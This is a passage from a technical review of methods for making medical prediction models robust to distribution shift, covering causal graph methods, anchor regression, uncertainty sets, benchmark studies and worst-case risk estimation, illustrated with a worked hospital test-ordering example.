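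The surgery estimator uses an interventional distribution, which deletes every arrow into a chosen variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so it can still use the effect of aspirin on chest pain. This discards too much when a variable has both an unstable arrow and a useful stable arrow into it. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure, and hospitals give different doses but record only whether a patient received the drug. The arrow from the drug to blood pressure is unstable, while the arrow from the patient's illness to blood pressure is stable. Deleting both would remove the information that blood pressure provides about the illness.

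A counterfactual distribution can delete a single arrow, here the one from the drug to blood pressure. The developer would estimate what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. If the drug adds 15 mmHg, a reading of 95 becomes 80, and the model can use the adjusted reading. But the developer has to know how much the drug adds at each hospital.

Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the three types are nested, so every stable conditional distribution can also be written as an interventional one, and every stable interventional one as a counterfactual one. A developer who finds no stable subset of features can therefore look for a stable prediction of another type. However, the more precise types require more knowledge. Data from the training hospital are always enough to estimate a conditional distribution, but an interventional one may not be identifiable. A counterfactual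 one also requires assumptions about the form of the equations that link the variables.

### I-SPEC

Few developers can draw a complete causal graph for 18 hospital variables. I-SPEC, the method of Subbaswamy and Saria, learns part of the graph from data. It pools the records of several hospitals, adds the hospital as a variable that no other variable can cause, and tests which variables remain related after accounting for others. Many graphs may fit the results equally well, so the method draws an arrowhead only where they all agree and leaves the other ends of the connections open. This partial graph also suggests which mechanisms differed between the hospitals.

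The developer then chooses which of those mechanisms to protect against changes in, and the algorithm searches for a prediction that is stable in every graph that fits the data. The proof assumes that the graph explains every case where two variables look unrelated in the data, so it doesn't cover cases where two effects happen to cancel out. It also assumes that the learned graph is correct, although the tests used to learn it can give wrong results in a finite sample.

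In their experiment on deaths in intensive care, Subbaswamy and Saria added an artificial link between death and the timing of laboratory tests. Twelve variables might have had mechanisms that differed between the three hospitals, but the researchers chose to protect against changes in only two, the type of admission and the time of the tests. They reasoned that administrative habits should not affect a patient's predicted risk, but that the model should respond to a difference in treatment that changed patients' bicarbonate levels, because it could be clinically relevant. For comparison, they trained one model without protection and another with protection against changes in all 12. The table gives median AUCs for models trained at the first hospital. The last column gives the median rank correlation between the predictions of models trained at different hospitals for the same patients.

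| Protection | Inputs used | AUC, hospital 1 | AUC, hospital 2 | AUC, hospital 3 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Two chosen mechanisms | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| All 12 mechanisms | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The fully protected model ranked patients most consistently. The strongest result, though, is that it was much less accurate than the others at every hospital, including the one where the artificial link had reversed. Limiting protection to two mechanisms lowered AUC by 0.05 at the first hospital and raised it by 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two.

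These gains are small, and the test was favourable. Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from the pooled records of all three hospitals, so the second and third were not really unseen, even though the prediction models were trained only at the first. The final model also left out both chosen variables, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the more precise interventional predictions work on patient data.

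### The price of stability

The 2019 hierarchy paper uses bicycle rental data to measure how much predictive performance is lost by requiring stability. The dataset has 17,379 hourly records over two years, and the task is to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained random forests on one season at a time and tested them on held-out data from the same season and on the other three seasons. The unstable model used all four features, while the stable one used only humidity and wind speed, which an automatic method had selected as having a stable relation to rentals.

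| | Unstable model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of squared errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model had a higher average error even in the seasons it had not seen, but its errors varied only a third as much. Whether that consistency is worth seven points of average error depends on how much a very bad season would matter. A company planning its bicycle fleet might accept the risk, but a hospital might not if a very bad season meant missing patients with sepsis.

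The result also depends on the features being stable, which they may not be. The automatic method chose them using data from all the seasons, which a developer facing an unseen season would not have. The paper on the surgery estimator analysed the same dataset with a diagram in which humidity, wind speed and temperature change with the season. If that diagram is right, no subset of the features is stable.

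In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues examined how much a new setting must differ from the training data before a stable model is preferable to an unstable one. One relation had a strength of 5 in the training data, and they drew its strength in new settings from a normal distribution centered on 5. Up to a standard deviation of about 3.1, the unstable model came closer, on average, to the best possible prediction for each setting. But its worst error was higher than the stable model's at every standard deviation they tried. They also tested a compromise that puts unstable features back into a stable model if doing so reduces the expected error. This requires the developer to state how likely changes of different sizes are, which is about as hard as choosing a radius.

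### Anchor regression

Full protection sacrifices predictive accuracy because it covers changes far larger than any hospital is likely to see. A developer can instead name the source of the change and limit the size of change to protect against. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method of the same name, in which the developer names an anchor, a variable that influences the others but that none of them influences. The anchor can be a label, such as the hospital or the period, or a number available only in the training data.

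Let $D$ be the anchor, for example an index of how deprived a patient's neighbourhood is, measured from its average. A linear model predicts $Y$ as $\gamma X$ and leaves an error $R=Y-\gamma X$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[R\mid D])^2\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is the part of the error that could have been predicted from the anchor, so it is large when the model is systematically too high in poor areas and too low in rich ones. If all relations are linear, the sum equals the worst expected squared error over all changes of the anchor that keep $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$ within $(1+\lambda)$ times its training value. With $\lambda=3$, the whole population may move by up to two standard deviations of the anchor. Minimizing the sum is ordinary regression at $\lambda=0$ and approaches full protection against changes in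 the anchor as $\lambda$ grows.

In a simple example, deprivation ($D$) affects both a current health score, $X=D+\text{noise}$, and a later outcome, $Y=D+\text{noise}$. If $D$ and the noise in $X$ each have variance 1, ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 0.5, anchor regression with $\lambda=3$ gives 0.8, and full protection gives 1. The table shows the expected squared errors, excluding the noise in $Y$, which no model can predict.

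| | Training population, $\mathbb{E}[D^2]=1$ | Declared limit, $\mathbb{E}[D^2]=4$ | Beyond the limit, $\mathbb{E}[D^2]=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Anchor regression, $\lambda=3$ | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Full protection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression is best at the declared limit. Beyond that limit its error grows, but much more slowly than that of ordinary regression.

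Subbaswamy and colleagues compared anchor regression with the surgery estimator on the bicycle data, testing on each season of each of the two years. Anchor regression had the lowest error, or tied for it, in five of the eight tests, and the surgery estimator did in the other three. In one of the five, the surgery estimator's error was 54.8, compared with 46.7 for anchor regression and 47.7 for ordinary regression. The researchers still prefer the surgery estimator's unlimited protection when safety matters and the next setting could be very different, because a developer using anchor regression may set the limit too low. This concern is reasonable, but the bicycle results suggest that unlimited protection can be a poor choice when the changes are moderate.

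### Anchors measured with error

Many plausible anchors are missing from hospital records, or the records contain only a rough substitute. The postcode, for example, is an imperfect guide to a patient's income. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, worked out what happens when a developer uses such a proxy in place of the anchor. With one anchor of variance 1 and one proxy, the method protects up to

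$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]\le 1+\lambda\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If half of the variance is noise and $\lambda=3$, the limit drops from 4 to 2.5, so the population may move by only 1.6 standard deviations instead of 2. The developer cannot simply choose a larger $\lambda$ to compensate, because $\rho$ cannot in general be determined from the data. A developer who ignores the noise will promise more protection than the model provides.

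A second proxy solves the problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. Let $W$ and $Z$ be the two proxies, each equal to the anchor plus noise. With one proxy, the penalty is $\mathbb{E}[RW]^2/\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, and the noise in $W$ inflates the denominator. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]}.$$

Because the two errors are independent, they average out of the product $WZ$, which restores the full guarantee. If there are several anchors, both proxies must reflect all of them, so two measures of income cannot protect against a change in smoking.

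Oberst and colleagues also let the developer target a particular shift. A hospital that expects its patients to become older can centre the set on the older population instead of the present one. This lowers the error if the expected shift happens and raises it if nothing changes.

Their test on real data used hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities. They held out each season in turn and used temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, cross-validation on the training seasons selected no protection. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for ordinary regression, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted version, which used the temperatures of the held-out season. Neither version did much worse than ordinary regression in any of the nine, but the average improvements are too small to show that anchors would matter in a hospital.

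### Limiting changes without linear equations

Anchor regression depends on linear relations. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, avoid that assumption by combining a selection diagram with a limit on reweighting. The developer marks the variables $Z$ that may change and declares how far their distribution may move:

$$Q=\nu(Z)\,P(\text{all other variables}\mid Z),\qquad \mathcal{D}(\nu\,\|\,P)\le\delta.$$

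Here $\nu$ is the new distribution of the marked variables, $\mathcal{D}$ is a measure such as the cap on weights, and $\delta$ is its limit. Their example is a diabetes model moved from a large city hospital to a small rural one, where patients have different ages. With a cap, the method amounts to the input-only reweighting of Duchi and colleagues, applied only to the marked variables.

The training procedure requires that the marked variables have no causes in the diagram and that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones. Age plausibly meets the first condition. Prescribing does not, because it depends on another variable, which is unrecorded in the lung cancer example. Singh and colleagues define their sets for such cases too, but leave the training problem to future work. The method can therefore limit changes in who the patients are, but not yet in what doctors do.

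### When a diagnostic model should use the variable that shifts

Many researchers respond to a shifting variable by leaving it out or by training the model to ignore it. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, argue that this can make a diagnostic model less robust. They consider a disease $Y$ that affects a measurement $X$, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and a characteristic $V$, such as age or body mass index, that influences both. By Bayes' rule,

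$$P(Y\mid X,V)\ \propto\ P(Y\mid V)\,P(X\mid Y,V).$$

The distribution of $V$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so a model that uses age stays valid when the hospital's age mix changes. In contrast, $P(Y\mid X)$ averages over the ages of the training patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have an enlarged heart, and that a certain ECG pattern appears in 80% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it. At a hospital where a quarter of patients are older, a patient with the pattern has a 50% risk of the condition. At one where 90% are older, the risk is 75%, but a model trained at the first hospital on the ECG alone will still predict 50%. A model that also uses age predicts 30% for a younger patient with the pattern and 77% for an older one, and these predictions are correct at both hospitals.

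The conclusion changes if $V$ and the disease are related only through an unrecorded common cause. Blaas and colleagues simulated this case and found that neither model was robust, that using $V$ could be worse than leaving it out, and that a model trained to ignore $V$ was slightly more robust than one that simply used $X$. Aspirin in the lung cancer example is such a variable, which is why a model that uses it in the ordinary way fails.

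The argument is therefore a reason not to ignore a variable automatically, and it is consistent with selection diagrams. If age causes the disease and nothing in the diagram causes age, $P(Y\mid X,do(V))$ equals $P(Y\mid X,V)$, so the surgery estimator would also use age. Blaas and colleagues note that many published models for ECGs and chest X-rays leave out age and sex even when the dataset includes them.

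It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In one simulation, where the biomarker rose with the disease in one group and fell with it in the other, a model without $V$ became worse than chance after a large shift. Blaas and colleagues also tested a neural network on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to 90%. The AUC fell for three of the four types of abnormality, with or without age as an input. Adding age raised the AUC only slightly, and not for every type, but did not lower it. Because they created the shift by sampling patients by age from the same collection, the disease rate at each age stayed about the same. Hospitals may differ in those rates too, and then $P(Y\mid V)$ would change and the guarantee would not apply.

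### From diagram to design

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, turn this reasoning into a design procedure. Developers and clinicians first agree on what to predict, from which inputs and in which settings. They then draw the causal graph, mark where shifts enter it, and check whether enough stable information remains for useful predictions. Finally, they choose a method. The paper does not test whether models designed this way perform better.

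One of its case studies concerns a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. The candidate inputs are p-tau217, a marker measured in blood or spinal fluid, and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil at the first signs and others only when symptoms are advanced, so the risk associated with a prescription varies by clinic. Butler and colleagues recommend using only the marker. They would keep the prescription as an input if the loss of accuracy at other clinics turned out to be small, because an unstable input can still be useful.

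Their recommendation works if the drug is only a sign of how advanced the disease is. If donepezil also delays severe symptoms, the diagram has an arrow from the drug to the outcome, and a change in prescribing changes how many patients with a given marker level become severely ill. The marker's relation to the outcome is then also unstable, and leaving out the drug doesn't fix it, just as leaving out aspirin didn't fix the relation between chest pain and lung cancer.

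Another case study concerns hospital readmission of patients with heart failure. Asthma appears protective in the records, as it did in the pneumonia case, but for a different reason. The training hospital admits only the sickest patients, and either severe asthma or severe heart failure can be enough for admission. Admitted patients without asthma therefore tend to have worse heart failure. A hospital with looser admission rules would see a weaker pattern or none. Recording intensive care would not help here, because the distortion comes from who is admitted, not how they are treated. Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, so that the kinds of patients who are rarely admitted count for more. Estimating that probability requires data on people the hospital did not admit, which its inpatient records do not contain.

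## How does the choice of uncertainty set change the guarantee for the same model?

The same model can have a worst-case error of 11.5% under one uncertainty set and 100% under another. An invented example shows how such figures can arise. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. Doctors order a blood test when they suspect the disease, and they have tested 80 of the sick patients and 45 of the healthy ones. A model flags every patient whose doctor ordered the test, whatever the result. It misses 20 sick patients and flags 45 healthy ones, so its error is 6.5%. Then the hospital starts testing everyone. The model now flags all 1,000 patients, including the 900 healthy ones, so its error rises to 90%.

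The table gives this model's worst-case error under several uncertainty sets. For comparison, it includes a model that flags nobody, which is wrong about the 100 sick patients before and after the change.

| What may change | Worst case, flag tested patients | Worst case, flag nobody | Includes universal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 10% | No |
| The mix of sick and healthy patients | 20% | 100% | No |
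| The share of patients tested, at fixed risks for tested and untested patients | 36% | 64% | No |
| The weight of any patient, up to 2 times | 13% | 20% | No |
| The test flags of up to 5% of patients | 11.5% | 10% | No |
| The weight of any patient, up to 20 times | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| The test flags of up to 87.5% of patients | 94% | 10% | Yes |
| The ordering policy, by any amount | 100% | 10% | Yes |

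### Where the figures come from

The model is wrong about 20% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones. The worst mixture of the two groups is a population in which everyone is sick, where the error is 20%. Universal testing does not produce a mixture of the original groups, because it changes the groups themselves by raising the share of healthy patients who get the test from 5% to 100%.

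An uncertainty set for covariate shift allows the share of patients tested to change but keeps the risk given the test flag fixed. Of the 125 tested patients, 45 are healthy, so the model is wrong about 36% of them, compared with 2.3% of the untested ones. The worst case is therefore a population in which everyone has been tested, and the bound is 36%. The hospital has the same inputs after the change, but its real error is 90%. The bound is too low because the set keeps the share of tested patients who are sick at 64%, and that share falls to 10% when doctors test everybody.

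With a cap of 2 on the density ratio, the 65 misclassified patients can become twice as common, so the worst-case error is 13%. Universal testing makes tested healthy patients 20 times as common, raising them from 4.5% of the population to 90%. A cap of 20 would include this shift, but the bound is already useless at a cap of about 15.4, where the 65 misclassified patients can make up the whole population and the worst-case error reaches 100%.

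If test flags may change while outcomes stay fixed, as in a Wasserstein set, each change can turn one correct classification into an error, so changing 5% of the flags raises the error rate by at most 5 points, to 11.5%. Universal testing changes the flags of 875 patients, so for a set that includes it, the bound on the error rate is 94%. The actual error rate under universal testing is slightly lower because 20 of those patients are sick, and testing them corrects a mistake.

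If the test-ordering policy may change by any amount, then in the worst case clinicians test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, and the model is wrong about everyone.

Any set that contains universal testing must give this model a bound of at least 90%, because that is the model's real error there. A better set therefore can't make this model safe, but it can lead training to a different one. Under each of the first four sets, robust training selects the model in the table that flags tested patients over the one that flags nobody. If even 5% of test flags may change, it selects the one that flags nobody, because that model's bound is 10% and the other's is 11.5%. A model that never finds the disease is no use to a doctor, so a developer who got this result should look for inputs that don't depend on test-ordering habits.

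*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) also limits how far the ordering policy may move, in this case for laboratory testing. Suppose every patient's odds of getting the test may rise by the same factor, up to ten. At a factor of ten, doctors test 98% of sick patients and 34% of healthy ones, and the model's error is 31%. As the permitted factor grows, testing becomes nearly universal and the bound approaches 90%. Limiting the shift gives a much more informative bound than the 100% for arbitrary policies, but the developer must know that testing will increase for everyone.

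### Tracing a loss of accuracy to its source

Which of these sets is worth having depends on the shifts that actually occur. To find out what kind of shift has harmed a model, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new settings on the kinds of cases that both contain. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on patients with inputs $x$ in the old setting, and $R_Q(x)$ the same in the new one. Let $S$ be a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings. Then

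$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

This is always true because the added terms cancel. In the testing example, tested patients are the only kind found both before and after the change, so $S$ contains only them. The table splits the rise in error, from 6.5% to 90%, into the three parts.

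| Source of the rise | Size in the example | Remedy that Cai and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of kinds that were already hard to predict | 36 − 6.5 = 29.5 points | Reweight the training data |
| A different risk for the same inputs | 90 − 36 = 54 points | Collect new outcomes or add inputs |
| Kinds of cases that were rare or absent in training | 0 points | Collect data on those cases |

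A single policy change shows up as both a covariate shift and a concept shift. The decomposition describes where the model lost accuracy, but a developer still has to work out why. Reweighting alone would not help here, because even if training gave all its weight to tested patients, 64% of them would still be sick and the best model would still flag everyone.

Developers do not usually know the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to predict from the inputs which setting a case comes from, then giving the most weight to cases the classifier cannot confidently assign. They also need some outcomes from the new setting, enough to test the model but not necessarily enough to train another. The method therefore diagnoses a model after the shift has occurred, and developers cannot use it to decide in advance which uncertainty set to declare.

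### Which shifts occur in practice?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this decomposition in a benchmark called WhyShift. They took five datasets on income, house moves, public health insurance, taxi rides and traffic accidents, and trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They looked at 169 pairs of training and test settings, mostly different states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs, though the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%. Both figures cover only cases where a model did badly, so they do not show that most differences between places are concept shifts. Many differences may do little harm and so would not be counted.

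Liu and colleagues selected seven settings to compare more closely. The accuracy figures below are for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows whether DRO methods were competitive with the other methods on the test data.

| Training and test settings | Outcome predicted | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
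| Younger to older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% | Yes |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | No |
| California to Oregon | Severity of accident | 21.6 | 60% | No |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | No |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | House move | 8.3 | 82% | Yes |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | No |
| New York City to Bogotá | Length of taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | Yes |

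The researchers created the age shift by sampling, while the other shifts are natural. DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings, including the one with no concept shift and the one with only concept shift. So the type of shift, at least at this level of detail, does not predict when DRO will do well.

These results are weak evidence against robust training as such. The DRO methods all used neural networks, while tree-based methods were competitive in six of the seven settings, so the type of model may explain some of DRO's poor results. The tree-based methods lost about as much accuracy as the others in a new setting, and probably did better there because they had fitted the training data better. The declared sets also had little to do with the shifts tested. Group DRO, for example, used sex or the hour of day as its groups, but the test data came from another state, city or year,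 so the guarantee did not cover those shifts. Still, a developer who doesn't know what will change is in much the same position, and the study suggests that DRO is not dependable in that case.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of settings, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how developers tuned it affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did.

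It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine, because WhyShift's data are all economic or traffic data, and Liu and colleagues say that medical data may show different kinds of shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks in five fields, including healthcare. It suggests that greater resistance to label shift, a change in how common the outcome is, could reduce the loss of accuracy in new settings. This is compatible with WhyShift, because label shift usually changes the risk for given inputs too. If half of the 1,000 patients were sick and doctors tested each group at the old rates, 94% of tested patients would be sick instead of 64%. Under the decomposition, that change is concept shift. An uncertainty set made of mixtures of sick and healthy patients would include it, but a set limited to covariate shifts would not.

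Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in such data because important inputs are missing, as intensive care was in the pneumonia case. They tested this on the income model, which lacked information about language. Adding each person's proficiency in English cut the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1, but made no significant difference to the fall between California and South Dakota. The input helped only because someone had worked out what differed between California and Puerto Rico.

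### Setting the radius with data from past or future sites

A developer who has chosen a type of set may still have to choose its size. In the testing example, the hospital's old records give no reason to choose a cap of 20 over a cap of 2, or to let 87.5% of test flags change instead of 5%, so the developer has to base the choice on other information.

The most direct way to choose a method's settings is to use a small validation dataset from the place of use. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings for models moved from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian data, selecting for the best average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, or the best accuracy in the worst subgroup, and these gave similar results. Choosing by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and the tree methods. However, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under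 Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that data from beyond the original research setting are often unavailable.

A radius chosen by validation at the new hospital may also be too small for the guarantee to apply there. Validation selects the radius whose model predicts best, and the resulting uncertainty set may not contain the hospital's population. The developer would then have a better model but no bound on its error at that hospital. Measuring the error on fresh patients there would give a more useful bound than the worst-case formula.

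Developers with several past sites can use the differences between them. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) describes a common rule for methods such as anchor regression, which is to permit shifts in proportion to those already seen:

$$M=\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top.$$

Here $\mu_e$ is how far the average inputs at site $e$ lie from a reference, $w_e$ is the site's weight, and $M$ limits the squared size of future shifts in each direction. The developer chooses the multiple $\gamma$. Suppose two equally weighted hospitals tested 7.5% and 17.5% of their patients, so that each is 5 points from their average of 12.5%. Universal testing is 87.5 points from that average, or 17.5 times as far. Covering that shift would take $\gamma=17.5^2\approx306$, which nobody would choose based on those two hospitals. If past sites never differed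 in some input, the rule allows no change in that input, however large $\gamma$ is.

If the new hospital's inputs are available, the developer can directly calculate how much they have shifted. In the example, the developer would see from the inputs that everyone gets the test, but not that the risk among tested patients had fallen from 64% to 10%.

### Using partial knowledge of the new setting

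Sometimes a developer has no records from the new setting but knows a few facts about it. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, build such facts into the training problem because they consider learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift hopeless in general. In their example, a heart-disease study recruited too many older men, but the developer may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45.

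Their method looks at all distributions that agree with the stated facts and takes the one closest to the training data in KL divergence:

$$P^f=\arg\min_{Q\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

$\Pi$ is the set of distributions that satisfy the facts. In effect, the method reweights the training patients as little as possible so that the sample satisfies them. It then places a small uncertainty set around the reweighted sample and trains the model for the worst case in that set.

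Suppose the developer in the testing example knows only that the new hospital tests everyone. The smallest reweighting consistent with this keeps the 125 tested patients and drops the rest. The model's error among them is 36%, the same as the covariate-shift bound and far too low. If the developer adds that 10% of patients are sick, the weights must turn the 125 patients into a population that is 10% sick and 90% healthy, and the error becomes 90%. (The theorem requires ranges instead of exact values, so these figures apply to very narrow ranges.) The additional fact is easy to justify, since testing more people does not make more of them ill. Adding it improves the guarantee here more than any adjustment of a radius around the old data would.

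The radius $r$ in this method allows for sampling error. With $n$ training patients, the probability that the expected loss under $P^f$ exceeds the calculated bound shrinks roughly like $e^{-rn}$. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, no method of the same general kind can give a lower bound with equal reliability. But the guarantee applies to $P^f$, which is the new population only if the stated facts determine it. They show that for any shift that introduces no new kinds of patients, some choice of facts would reproduce it. However, finding those facts generally requires the density ratio, which the developer does not know.

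### Fixing an acceptable loss instead

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a radius. The developer states an acceptable loss $\tau$, and training looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance from the training sample $\hat P$ to the population. The fragility $k$ limits how fast the loss can rise above $\tau$ as $W$ increases. The guarantee therefore applies to a population at any distance, although it weakens as that distance increases.

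In the testing example, let distance be the share of patients whose test flags change, with outcomes fixed. If the hospital accepts an error of 10%, it can choose the model that flags nobody, which has a fragility of zero because its error never rises. If the hospital accepts only 8%, it must reject that model and choose the one that flags tested patients. That model has a fragility of 0.98, so its bound under universal testing is about $8+0.98\times87.5=94\%$. A clinician may find it easier to name a tolerable error than a Wasserstein radius, but lowering that error from 10% to 8% changes which model the hospital chooses.

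*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares robust satisficing with Wasserstein DRO by bounding the excess loss, which is how much worse a model does in the new setting than the best possible model there. For ordinary training, the bound grows with the distance between the two settings. For DRO, it depends only on the distance from the new setting to the edge of the uncertainty set, plus a penalty that grows with the set's radius. For robust satisficing, it grows with the whole distance at a lower rate, plus a penalty that grows with the extra loss the developer accepts. These are upper bounds, so a smaller one need not mean a better model. In the paper's illustration, DRO with any radius below 1 leads to the same decision as ordinary training, and its bound is never lower than the bound for ordinary training.

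When the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction, DRO should do better in theory, because the developer can set its radius to that size. Li and colleagues simulated a shop that had to stock two products before knowing the demand, with shifts in 500 random directions. DRO generally had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. When the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing should do better in theory. In simulations of ten shops where demand rose much more than expected, it was cheaper than DRO if stocking up in advance cost little.

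A hospital that plans to expand testing but does not know by how much has this second kind of knowledge, so robust satisficing might suit it. The experiments were all about stock, though, and none used patient data.

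## Can the worst case be estimated before deployment?

Hospitals that buy a prediction model and regulators that must approve it usually cannot retrain it. To find out how badly the finished model would do if, for example, doctors ordered tests differently, they only need to estimate that model's worst-case risk. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a way to do this with data from a single hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical AI, funded the work.

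### The worst subsample

The user first names the variables whose distribution must stay the same, $F$, and those that may shift, $W$. The remaining variables, $V$, depend on these in the same way as before. The joint distribution is then

$$P(F,W,V)=P(F)\,P(W\mid F)\,P(V\mid W,F),$$

and only the middle factor may change. To study a change in test ordering, the user would let $W$ be whether doctors ordered the test, and put the disease and the patient characteristics that doctors consider into $F$.

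The user also chooses a fraction, $1-\alpha$. The method looks for the subsample of that size with the highest average loss. It may select patients only by $F$ and $W$, and the subsample must have the same mix of fixed characteristics as the full sample. If $\mu(W,F)$ is the expected loss for patients with given values of $W$ and $F$, and $h(W,F)$ is the share of those patients who enter the subsample, the problem is

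$$\max_{0\le h\le 1}\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,F)\,\mu(W,F)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,F)\mid F\big]=1-\alpha.$$

This caps the weights separately for each group of patients with the same fixed characteristics. At a fraction of 20%, an ordering decision can become at most five times as common within a group.

In the hospital example, 100 of the 1,000 patients are sick, and the model flags everyone whose doctor ordered the test. If disease status is fixed and test ordering may shift, the worst subsamples are as follows.

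| Fraction of patients in the subsample | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 0% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without the constraint on disease status, the worst 10% would have an error of 65% instead of 55%, because it could include all 20 untested sick patients. At least a fifth of the subsample would then be sick, even though a new ordering policy doesn't change who is sick. In a similar comparison on a real diagnostic model, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the worst case under covariate shift had a very different age distribution from the original data, while the worst case under a shift in test ordering did not.

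### Estimating it from a sample

In the example, the model's error is known for every combination of test and disease. With real patients and a variable like age, few people share exactly the same values, so the expected loss has to come from a second model. The procedure has these steps:

1. Split the evaluation patients into parts (ten in the study described below) and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from $W$ and $F$.
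3. On the same parts, estimate a threshold $\hat\eta$ for each kind of patient, such that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the predicted losses lie above it.
4. In the part set aside, select the patients whose predicted loss exceeds their threshold ($\hat h_i=1$ for them and 0 for everyone else).
5. Repeat for each part, and average over all $n$ patients:

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\eta_i+\frac{(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+ +\hat h_i(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

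Apart from the last term, this is the CVaR formula with a separate threshold for each kind of patient. The last term corrects the second model's mistakes by comparing the selected patients' actual losses $\ell_i$ with the predicted ones. If the second model underestimates those losses by 0.05 on average, the correction adds about 0.05 to the estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator debiased. Flexible models learn slowly and smooth over extremes, and without the correction their errors would carry over into the estimate.

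The confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, but it relies on assumptions that the user cannot fully check. The largest errors in the predicted losses and in the thresholds must shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. If they shrink more slowly, the interval may be wrong, and if they don't shrink to zero, the estimate may be wrong too. The method also assumes that predicted losses do not cluster exactly at the threshold. Such ties occur when $W$ is a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, so Subbaswamy and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to break them.

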